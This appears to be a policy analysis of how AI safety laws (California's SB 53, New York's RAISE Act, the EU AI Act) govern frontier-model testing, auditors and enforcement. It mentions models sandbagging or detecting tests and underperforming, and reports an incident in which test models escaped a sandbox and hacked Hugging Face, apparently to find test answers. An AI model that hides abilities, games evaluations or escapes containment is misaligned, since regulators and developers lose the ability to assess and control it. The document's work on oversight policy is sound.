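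| Inspection | Departures from the plan and gaps in the records | False records, and poor designs if inspectors lack expertise |
| Auditors whom the developer pays | Technical faults | Faults that the auditor has a reason to overlook |
| The regulator's own tests | Abilities that the developer failed to find | Abilities that the regulator also fails to find |

Prior approval deals most directly with the incentive to write a vague plan. Coglianese and Lazer expect early involvement by the regulator to help when firms might otherwise treat planning as a formality. Early involvement also lets officials share what they have learned from other firms. But reviews can become backlogged, as they did at the Department of Agriculture. If a review takes years, firms must either keep outdated plans or use new ones that nobody has checked. A regulator with ten developers should be able to avoid this if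 it has enough staff to review changes within weeks.

Requiring developers to file their plans costs the regulator much less. A dated copy makes it hard for a developer to lower a threshold after seeing a test result and claim it was always that low. But a filed plan doesn't improve a test if nobody reads it. Publishing the plan would let outside researchers read it too. In Massachusetts, firms' plans are confidential, which removes any public pressure.

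Inspection works best when the evidence lasts. Coglianese and Lazer contrast refrigeration equipment, which an inspector can check on an occasional visit, with the cleanliness of work surfaces, which a plant may neglect as soon as the inspector leaves. AI testing involves both kinds of evidence. If the developer keeps its records, an inspector can check the number of participants and the settings months later. An inspector would find it much harder to tell from records whether the testers really tried to draw out the model's worst behavior, and would have to watch some of the testing or question the testers in private.

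Inspectors also depend on the firm's account of what happened while they were away. One critic of HACCP, cited by Coglianese and Lazer, warned that firms have little reason not to falsify records unless the law protects whistleblowers or gives someone else a reason to check. AI developers could make records harder to falsify by having their software automatically save every prompt and answer in a form that staff could not alter.

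### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Private auditors could provide expertise that a new regulator lacks. They can specialise, and they add to the government's capacity. Even voluntary audits can be useful, because a regulator can concentrate its own inspections on the firms that decline them.

But like a private regulator that competes for business, an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. The regulator must then watch the auditor as well as the developer and, when a violation comes to light, work out whether a competent auditor would have caught it.

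An auditor's incentive to please its clients may be stronger in frontier AI than in most industries. A firm that audits thousands of food plants loses little business if one of them leaves. An auditor of frontier AI has only about ten possible clients, so if it upset one developer it could lose a tenth of its market, and the others might notice. The developer also controls the auditor's access, and an auditor that refused poor terms might lose the contract to one that accepted them.

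Honest auditors can fail too, as the evaluators in the sandbagging experiment did. If an auditor misses a dangerous ability, a regulator may be unable to tell whether the auditor was lenient, careless or facing a very hard problem. This makes it risky to rely on penalties for bad audits and is a good reason to remove the conflict of interest in advance.

The regulator could choose each developer's auditor and pay the auditor from a fee charged to all developers. It could fix the length of the contract so that a developer couldn't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding. It could also set the minimum access auditors must have and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit. These rules would make auditors less likely to overlook problems deliberately, but wouldn't make them more skilled at finding them.

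### Retesting by the regulator

The regulator's own tests are the best protection against weak elicitation, because they don't rely on the developer's account of how hard it tried. The Department of Agriculture similarly tests meat for Salmonella as well as checking meat plants' plans.

A retest by the regulator can expose a flaw in a developer's test, but it can't confirm that the test was sound. Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot help novices with a dangerous laboratory step. If the regulator's testers get that help within a week, this is strong evidence that the developer's test was poor. If they fail, the model may be safe, or both groups may have missed the same ability. The model might even have detected both tests and underperformed.

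The regulator would not have to retest every model. Suppose it retested one in four and detected weak elicitation half the time. A developer that tested badly would then have a 12.5% chance of getting caught on each release. With a maximum fine of $300 million, the expected penalty would be up to $37.5 million, which is more than a delay costing $20 million. With a maximum of $1 million, the expected penalty would be at most $125,000. Even if the regulator retested every model and never missed a fault, a $1 million fine alone would not be enough to deter the developer.

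These calculations also assume that running a weak test is illegal, but it may not be if the law only requires developers to follow their published plans. The National Academies advise regulators to consider their ability to audit and inspect before adopting flexible rules of this kind. An AI regulator would also need the legal power to reject a badly planned test.

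## California's SB 53

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write down how they deal with catastrophic risk, publish the document and follow it. The Attorney General can sue a developer that departs from its document. The document does not need prior government approval, and no California agency can reject a badly planned test under the law.

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, replaced a more demanding bill. In 2024 the legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess a model before release, hire an outside auditor and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of researchers for advice, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Wiener then wrote SB 53, which draws on that advice.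 It passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026.

Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

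### The duties clause by clause

The developers' main duties are in sections 22757.12 and 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code. The table follows the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

| Clause | What it requires | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| 22757.12(a) | A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework covering ten matters | Management-based |
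| 22757.12(b)(1) | It must review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate | Management-based, with a prescriptive interval |
| 22757.12(b)(2) | It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Prescriptive |
| 22757.12(c)(1) | Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, with seven items such as intended uses and supported languages | Prescriptive |
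| 22757.12(c)(2) | A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Prescriptive about the report's contents, not about the tests |
| 22757.12(d) | A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses | Prescriptive, with an option for the developer to set the timing |
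| 22757.12(e) | No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not make them about its compliance with its framework | A ban on deception, which fits none of the four kinds well |
| 22757.12(f) | A developer that redacts a published document must explain why and keep the full version for five years | Prescriptive |
| 22757.13(c) | Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Prescriptive |
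| 22757.14 | State agencies must report each year on whistleblowers' reports and on whether the law's definitions need updating | No duty on developers |
| 22757.15 | A large developer pays up to $1 million per violation | Penalty for breaching the duties above |

SB 53 sets no safety result that a model must reach, so it contains no performance-based rule for models. It also has no general duty like SB 1047's proposed ban on unreasonably risky models. If a trial showed that a model doubled novices' success at building a virus, SB 53 alone would not stop the model's release, and only the developer's own framework could.

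The prescriptive clauses are mostly about documents and deadlines, which go out of date slowly.

The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. A developer with revenue below $500 million must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but faces no fine under this section if it doesn't. Even for large developers, the section doesn't list failing to carry out the annual review or keep unredacted documents, though a developer could still be liable for skipping the review if its framework promised one.

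### Ten matters and no named test

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" these matters:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
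5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased models from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including models that get round oversight.

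The second matter is the closest the law comes to requiring a test, because a developer can't assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold without some kind of evaluation. But the developer chooses the threshold, the test, the participants and how much effort to put into elicitation. The fifth matter doesn't require outside evaluators, so a developer could explain that it uses them only for cybersecurity, or that its own staff do the work.

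The list also lets each developer describe what counts as a substantial modification. The statute therefore does not have to define "new model," which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider hard to do, but a developer that defines "substantial modification" narrowly will have to publish fewer reports.

The law is more specific about which dangers count. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's or user's control. It excludes risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. Beam's developer, which used Kimi K3 as its comparison, therefore couldn't rely on this exception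 for information available only from Kimi K3. It could still use a rival's model as the baseline for its own threshold, because the law doesn't set a threshold.

The transparency report doesn't fill the gap in testing. A large developer has to summarise the assessments it conducted under its framework, but that framework could provide for just one short test.

### How little a developer could write

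*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that a company could comply by stating that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The Assembly committee's analysis gives this reading some support. It describes the bill as prescribing no particular standards and requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

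A developer would probably break the law if it wrote in its framework that it had no protocols. The law defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and such a statement hardly fits that definition. The developer must also "implement" the framework, which presupposes that it contains something to carry out. The legislature also told courts to interpret the law liberally in favour of its purposes, after finding that some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient".

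The penalty section gives the Attorney General a way to make this argument, because it covers a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". Publishing something with the right title is not enough. How far the phrase goes is less certain, as three invented passages about biological thresholds illustrate:

| What the framework contains | The Attorney General's case |
|---|---|
| Nothing about thresholds | Strong, because a required matter is missing |
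| "We assess thresholds using appropriate methods." | Arguable, because this barely describes how the developer approaches the matter |
| "Two employees question each model for an afternoon. We consider it dangerous if it gives them complete instructions for a weapon." | Weak, because the developer has described its method clearly, although the method is poor |

Under the phrase "compliant document", the Attorney General can challenge missing or empty descriptions, but probably not bad tests. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by describing a weak test clearly than by describing a good one vaguely. Once the framework is in force, developers have the opposite incentive, because a vague promise is harder to break. A cautious lawyer would presumably advise them to describe the process in detail but keep the thresholds loose.

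California has few ways to demand more detail in frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, treats the level of detail as a choice the state still has to make. But SB 53 doesn't authorise any agency to make rules about what frameworks contain. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions of who is covered, as FPF's *California's SB 53* notes, but the legislature replaced that limited power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology. The state could issue guidance, or the Attorney General could sue over a framework that lacks detail and let a court decide, but a binding list of contents would need an amendment.

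### What the Attorney General can enforce

Three provisions give the law force, and the most important requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If a developer commits in its framework to an uplift trial with 150 novices before each release but recruits only 90, it has broken the law, even though the law never mentions uplift trials. In effect, the developer writes its own prescriptive rule and the state enforces it.

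The second is the ban on materially false or misleading statements. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim that a model is safe could still be illegal. The ban is also the best way to challenge a weak test. If a developer published that "extensive testing found no significant help to novices" after one afternoon of questions, the Attorney General could argue that the word "extensive" was misleading. That argument would fail if the developer had disclosed that the test lasted an afternoon.

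The good-faith exception applies only to statements. The law has no matching exception for a developer that sincerely misreads its own framework and fails to follow it.

The third is the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The law doesn't define what counts as a single violation. A developer that skipped a promised test on five models has presumably committed five violations, but it is less clear whether a missing safeguard counts once or once for each day the model is available. It now takes 20 maximum fines to match the cost of a $20 million delay, compared with two under the earlier cap of $10 million.

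A developer can also lawfully escape a burdensome commitment by changing its framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission, and the new version can be less strict than the old one. On the plain wording, a developer could weaken a threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. The Attorney General might argue that a developer must follow its published framework until it publishes a new one. That would be the better rule, but the text doesn't settle the point.

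The duty to justify a change still has some value, because a developer that dropped a safeguard just before a release would have to explain why in public, and a false explanation could violate the ban on misleading statements. But ARI is right that a company can discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy. The duty to comply with a framework is therefore most effective against a developer that breaks its commitments quietly or by accident.

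Breaches that aren't public are hard to detect, because SB 53 sets up no inspections and doesn't require developers to hand over test records. ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. But legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections, which could exclude some of the outside testers who see a model before release. An employee who knows that a test was weak may also have no violation to report if the test matched the framework's description.

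### Whether SB 53 is only a transparency law

Many people describe SB 53 as a transparency law, including its author, Senator Scott Wiener. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (July 2025) presented it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. The description appeals to both supporters and critics. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. ARI considers transparency insufficient.

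SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks as well as disclose them. Suppose a developer's framework promises an outside evaluation before every release, but the developer skips it for one model and admits this in the transparency report. The developer can be fined under SB 53 for failing to comply with its framework, even though it would not have violated a pure disclosure law, since everything it published was true.

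Shortly before the law was signed, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in violation of the safety policy it had published in August 2025, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. At the time this was embarrassing, but since January 2026 a large developer that departs from its framework in the same way has risked a penalty. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into accountability the state can enforce, and ARI also accepts that the law holds developers to their commitments.

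SB 53 is management-based in Coglianese and Lazer's sense because it requires firms to write a plan, publish it and follow it. The transparency label fairly describes how the law deals with the quality of those plans. A developer must keep the promises in its framework, but only the framework's readers, such as journalists, customers and researchers, can object that the promises are too modest.

Ziosi and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify", because companies design their own risk management and government bodies can check their claims. The law relies more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, but the law gives it no power to repeat a test or question the people who ran it.

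### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

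OpenAI denied breaking the law, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). It argued that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and it had tried to clarify it in the safety report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

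On the Midas Project's reading of the ambiguous sentence, the Attorney General would only have to show that OpenAI rated the model "high" and left out the safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, a court would also have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. That question is harder and could depend on the quality of OpenAI's tests, because OpenAI had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project doubted OpenAI's conclusion that the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

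OpenAI was free to publish its clarification in a safety report if it only explained what the framework already meant. But if the clarification narrowed the requirement, it may have been a material change, in which case OpenAI would have had to publish a modified framework with a justification. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether they should interpret a framework that way.

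The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No lawsuit or penalty over the release seems to have become public since. Investigations can be confidential, so this doesn't clear OpenAI, but it leaves developers without a ruling on how strictly they must read their own frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

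### Framework changes and the Hugging Face hack

OpenAI and other developers have published frameworks. However, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels.

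KQED doesn't date these changes or identify the documents, so its report isn't evidence that any of the four companies broke the law. SB 53 would have permitted the changes if the companies published them with reasons. If the finding is accurate, requiring companies to explain changes has not been enough to preserve their most expensive promises.

Thresholds can still affect what a developer does. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work until it could strengthen security. It said the extra security caused "great cost and delays" to its research. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company had other reasons to be careful because it had just suffered a serious incident, so it is hard to know how much SB 53 contributed.

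That incident took place in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had switched off their safety filters to get an accurate result, which is good practice in elicitation. The models escaped from their closed test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack, which it stopped itself.

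California found that the hack fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
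- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the scale of a catastrophe. The gap exists mainly because legislators had limited the definition to incidents with actual harm. KQED also attributes it to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but that exclusion applies only to the fourth item, and only where the evaluation was designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's evaluation was measuring hacking. The fourth item might have applied if the models had deceived OpenAI to escape, but KQED describes them exploiting a software flaw instead.

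A month later OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to strengthen it. As Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stricter security requirements. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said these rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply, but accepted that the rules might be necessary.

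### Proposals for state standards

The state has since begun to consider taking some decisions away from developers. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state certify independent organisations to assess AI models. The audits are voluntary, and taking part would be relevant to a developer's liability in a later lawsuit but would not decide it (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave officials until May 2027 to publish the certification criteria. It also called for advice on placing independent evaluators inside large developers' laboratories, having outsiders verify frameworks and widening the definition of a critical safety incident.

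The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. Under them, the state would set baseline standards instead of the companies, and developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

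"Baseline standards" could mean any of the four kinds of rule. If the standards listed what a good testing plan must contain and let an independent evaluator reject a poor one, they would close the law's largest gap while keeping it management-based.

These are only recommendations, and the legislature would have to turn most of them into law. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. A bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028.

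## New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature at first went further than California's. In June 2025 it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned companies from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies most of its wording from California's SB 53. It drops the ban but creates a state office with the power to make rules, which SB 53 does not do.

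### The ban on unreasonable risk

The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025, bill S6953-B), combined a general duty with management-based ones. Under the general duty, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a crime without meaningful human intervention.

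If testing had shown that a model doubled novices' success at building a virus, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the model's release. The case would not have been easy to win, because under the bill a developer was responsible for an attack carried out by someone else only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, the attack was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of that conduct, and a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

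The ban also applied to a developer that kept a dangerous model for use in its own business, except for purposes such as developing and evaluating models.

Reason Foundation objected in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the bill gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. This overstates the power, since the attorney general would have had to convince a court. But developers would have had little guidance until courts ruled on some cases. Hochul similarly complained in her approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*).

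### Test records detailed enough to replicate

S6953-B would also have required each large developer to write and implement a safety and security protocol describing in detail how the developer would test whether a model posed an unreasonable risk. The tests had to cover whether that risk would grow if someone modified the model, ran it with more computing power or combined it with other software, and whether the model could evade control or help create another frontier model. The bill did not name a test or set a pass mark.

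A separate clause required developers to record their specific tests and results, "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. They had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. This was a prescriptive rule of a kind that goes out of date slowly. A developer that questioned its model for one afternoon would have had to keep the questions, and probably the model's settings, so that someone else could repeat the test and see that it covered little.

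The clause did not give outsiders a right to see the records. The attorney general could ask for the protocol, but the bill did not mention similar access to test results. The records would therefore have mattered most in an investigation or a lawsuit.

### How S8828 replaced it

Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won back a few stricter provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature pass the agreed amendments, as the law firm Davis Polk explains.

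Those amendments are in S8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a new one of the same name. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after she signed it, so it seems to have been formally in force for about a week.

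| | S6953-B (June 2025) | S8828 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of an unreasonably risky model | Banned (general duty) | No ban |
| Safeguards | Whatever is appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk (general duty) | Whatever the developer's own framework promises (management-based) |
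| Testing plan | A detailed procedure for judging unreasonable risk (management-based) | A detailed account of how the developer defines and assesses its own thresholds (management-based) |
| Test records | Enough detail for others to replicate the tests (prescriptive) | No equivalent |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders against a breach | Yes | The act does not provide for them |

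As in California, a developer whose tests reveal a serious danger can now release the model anyway unless its own framework forbids it. The change from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold could also leave some developers uncovered. City & State points out that some AI companies raise billions from investors while earning little, and that companies in China tend to have lower revenue.

### Differences from California

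California's SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. New York's law covers the same ten but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A sentence such as "We assess thresholds using appropriate methods" might barely pass in California but would almost certainly fail in New York. A detailed description of a poor test, however, would probably comply in both states. The extra detail helps enforcement more than it improves the tests, because it makes developers' promises more precise.

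Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The period can begin before a company has finished investigating, as soon as it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. However, New York uses the same narrow list of incidents as California, so this rule probably wouldn't have covered the hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 either. The bill S6953-B might well have covered it, because its list included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls, provided the incident was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

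Large developers must also register with the new office, which is part of the Department of Financial Services, by filing a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. Unlike Hadfield's proposed register, the act does not let the office refuse or suspend a registration on safety grounds, so registration is not a licence. The office can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a large developer.

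The registered companies share the office's costs, which could matter more than the registration itself. If the office spent $15 million a year on specialist staff and ten developers split the cost equally, each would pay $1.5 million. New York could then afford people who can recognise a weak test, although the act doesn't let them reject one.

The higher penalty for repeat violations makes a modest difference. A developer would have to pay the maximum for eight violations before the fines exceeded the cost of a $20 million delay. In California it would take 20 violations to match that cost, and under S6953-B two would have exceeded it. A developer that broke one promise in its framework could face penalties in both states, because New York's duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

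New York's act does not protect whistleblowers, which makes it weaker than California's in one important way. The attorney general's office has publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, but using it does not protect them from dismissal.

### What the office could require under section 1429

Section 1429 lets the new office adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency, such as having developers send it their frameworks.

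The argument that this power covers testing rests mainly on the first part. The act requires a developer to describe in detail how it assesses its thresholds, but doesn't define "in detail". A rule could define it by requiring each framework to state who takes part in the tests, how long testers spend on elicitation and what they compare the model with. The attorney general can already seek a penalty if a developer fails to publish a "compliant document", so the rule would have some force. The act's opening findings also mention developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, which suggests a purpose beyond disclosure. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the authority as broad and says the department may seek a leading role in regulating AI, as it has had with cybersecurity.

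A developer challenging such a rule would reply that an agency can't implement a duty that the act doesn't contain. Nothing in S8828 requires a particular test or a minimum standard of testing. The only additional requirements mentioned in section 1429 concern reporting and publication, and there would be little need to mention them if the office could already impose anything that improved safety. The developer could also point to the negotiations. The legislature repealed the ban on unreasonable risk and the rule on test records, and a court might not let an agency bring them back.

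The narrower reading is more convincing where the office wants to order a test. But it still leaves the office considerable influence over how developers describe and document their testing, as some possible rules illustrate:

| Possible rule | How strong the office's authority looks |
|---|---|
| Send the framework to the office | Very strong, because section 1429 names this |
| State the participants, hours of elicitation and comparison group in the framework | Strong, because this explains what "in detail" means |
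| Send the office the prompts, settings and results of each test | Fairly strong, because this is a reporting requirement |
| Hire an outside evaluator before every release | Weak, because the act only requires a developer to describe how it handles the use of third parties |
| Run a trial with 150 novices, or keep a model below a set score | Very weak, because the act contains no such duty |

The third rule would restore much of what the legislature removed, because developers would have to keep test records in order to submit them. The office would have to handle these records carefully, since they might contain dangerous information about weapons. The act expressly exempts incident reports and summaries about internal use from public-records requests, but it doesn't mention test records.

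None of the likely rules would make a weak test illegal. For example, a developer required to state its hours of elicitation could comply by reporting only two. The office could then compare that figure with other developers' and draw attention to it in its annual report. That would put useful pressure on the developer, but the office could not demand a better test.

### Preparations for January 2027

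The office is now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, who previously led compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and was still hiring for it (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

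DIGIT does not seem to have proposed any rules under section 1429 by early December, and rules proposed now would probably not be final when the law takes effect. When the Department of Financial Services drafted rules for "buy now, pay later" lenders, it planned an early round of comments and then 60 days of public comment on the formal proposal, according to PYMNTS's *New York Seeks Public Comment on Proposed BNPL Regulations*. On that timetable, a proposal published in early December would stay open for comment until February. Developers will therefore probably have to decide for themselves at first what "in detail" means.

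The state also plans to test models itself. In November Hochul announced a centre that will independently test frontier systems and train safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give such a centre access to unreleased models, so the centre may have to rely on their cooperation or test the versions that customers use.

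Gounardes and Assembly Member Jordan Wright already introduced a stronger bill, the RAISE Act 2.0, in late October. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes its main provisions. State-licensed independent examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. DIGIT could limit the computing power that a developer uses for training or automated AI research, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. The bill would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, whatever their revenue. Gounardes is seeking a new statute for outside examiners, which is mild evidence for the narrow reading of section 1429, although he may simply not want to leave the decision to DIGIT.

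### Federal pre-emption

Federal law could override both states' acts, which is known as pre-emption. On December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the original bill, President Donald Trump issued an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and created a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with it. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The federal government would need an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Berman and Oberfield considered it an open question whether lawsuits based on the order could succeed, though they expected early and frequent challenges to New York's law.

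Spangler reported that in September 2026 the White House was still arguing that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation. In early November Ben Snyder of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told StateScoop that the lack of a federal AI policy strengthened the case for more state regulation. New York opened registration and set up its enforcement unit that month despite the federal opposition.

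The complaint about a patchwork is weak for frameworks, because New York copied most of California's wording and a developer can write one document for both states. It is stronger for New York's registration and fees, which California doesn't require. The different deadlines for reporting incidents add only a small burden, since a company that reports within 72 hours meets both.

If Congress or the courts displaced the two laws, developers' frameworks would become voluntary again, and a developer that skipped a promised test would risk only its reputation. A successful constitutional argument against one state's framework duty would probably threaten the other's, because the wording is so similar. A narrower ruling might do less damage, because S8828 allows the rest of the act to survive if a court strikes down one part. New York could lose its registration scheme, for example, and still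 hold developers to their frameworks.

A new federal law could also replace New York's incident reporting rule without overriding it, because DIGIT may let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's if it is at least as strict. The act has no similar option for frameworks, so developers would still have to publish and follow them unless the federal law expressly displaced that duty or conflicted with it.

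## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Neither state law orders a developer to test its models, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation". The provider is usually the company that developed the model and put it on the European market. A provider that runs no tests breaks the law, regardless of what it committed to in its own framework.

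Systemic risk means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, such as a threat to public health, public security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two state laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate other models as posing this risk. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so a start-up with a very capable model has the same basic duties as Google.

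These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

### An order to test without a pass mark

Article 55(1)(a) requires the provider to evaluate its model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", so the provider's own opinion doesn't decide whether a method is good enough. The provider must also conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, to identify and reduce systemic risks. Testing an unrelated ability, such as grammar, would not meet this requirement.

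But the clause doesn't name a test or set a score. A provider that conducted a well-run trial would comply with point (a) even if the trial showed that the model doubled novices' success at building a virus.
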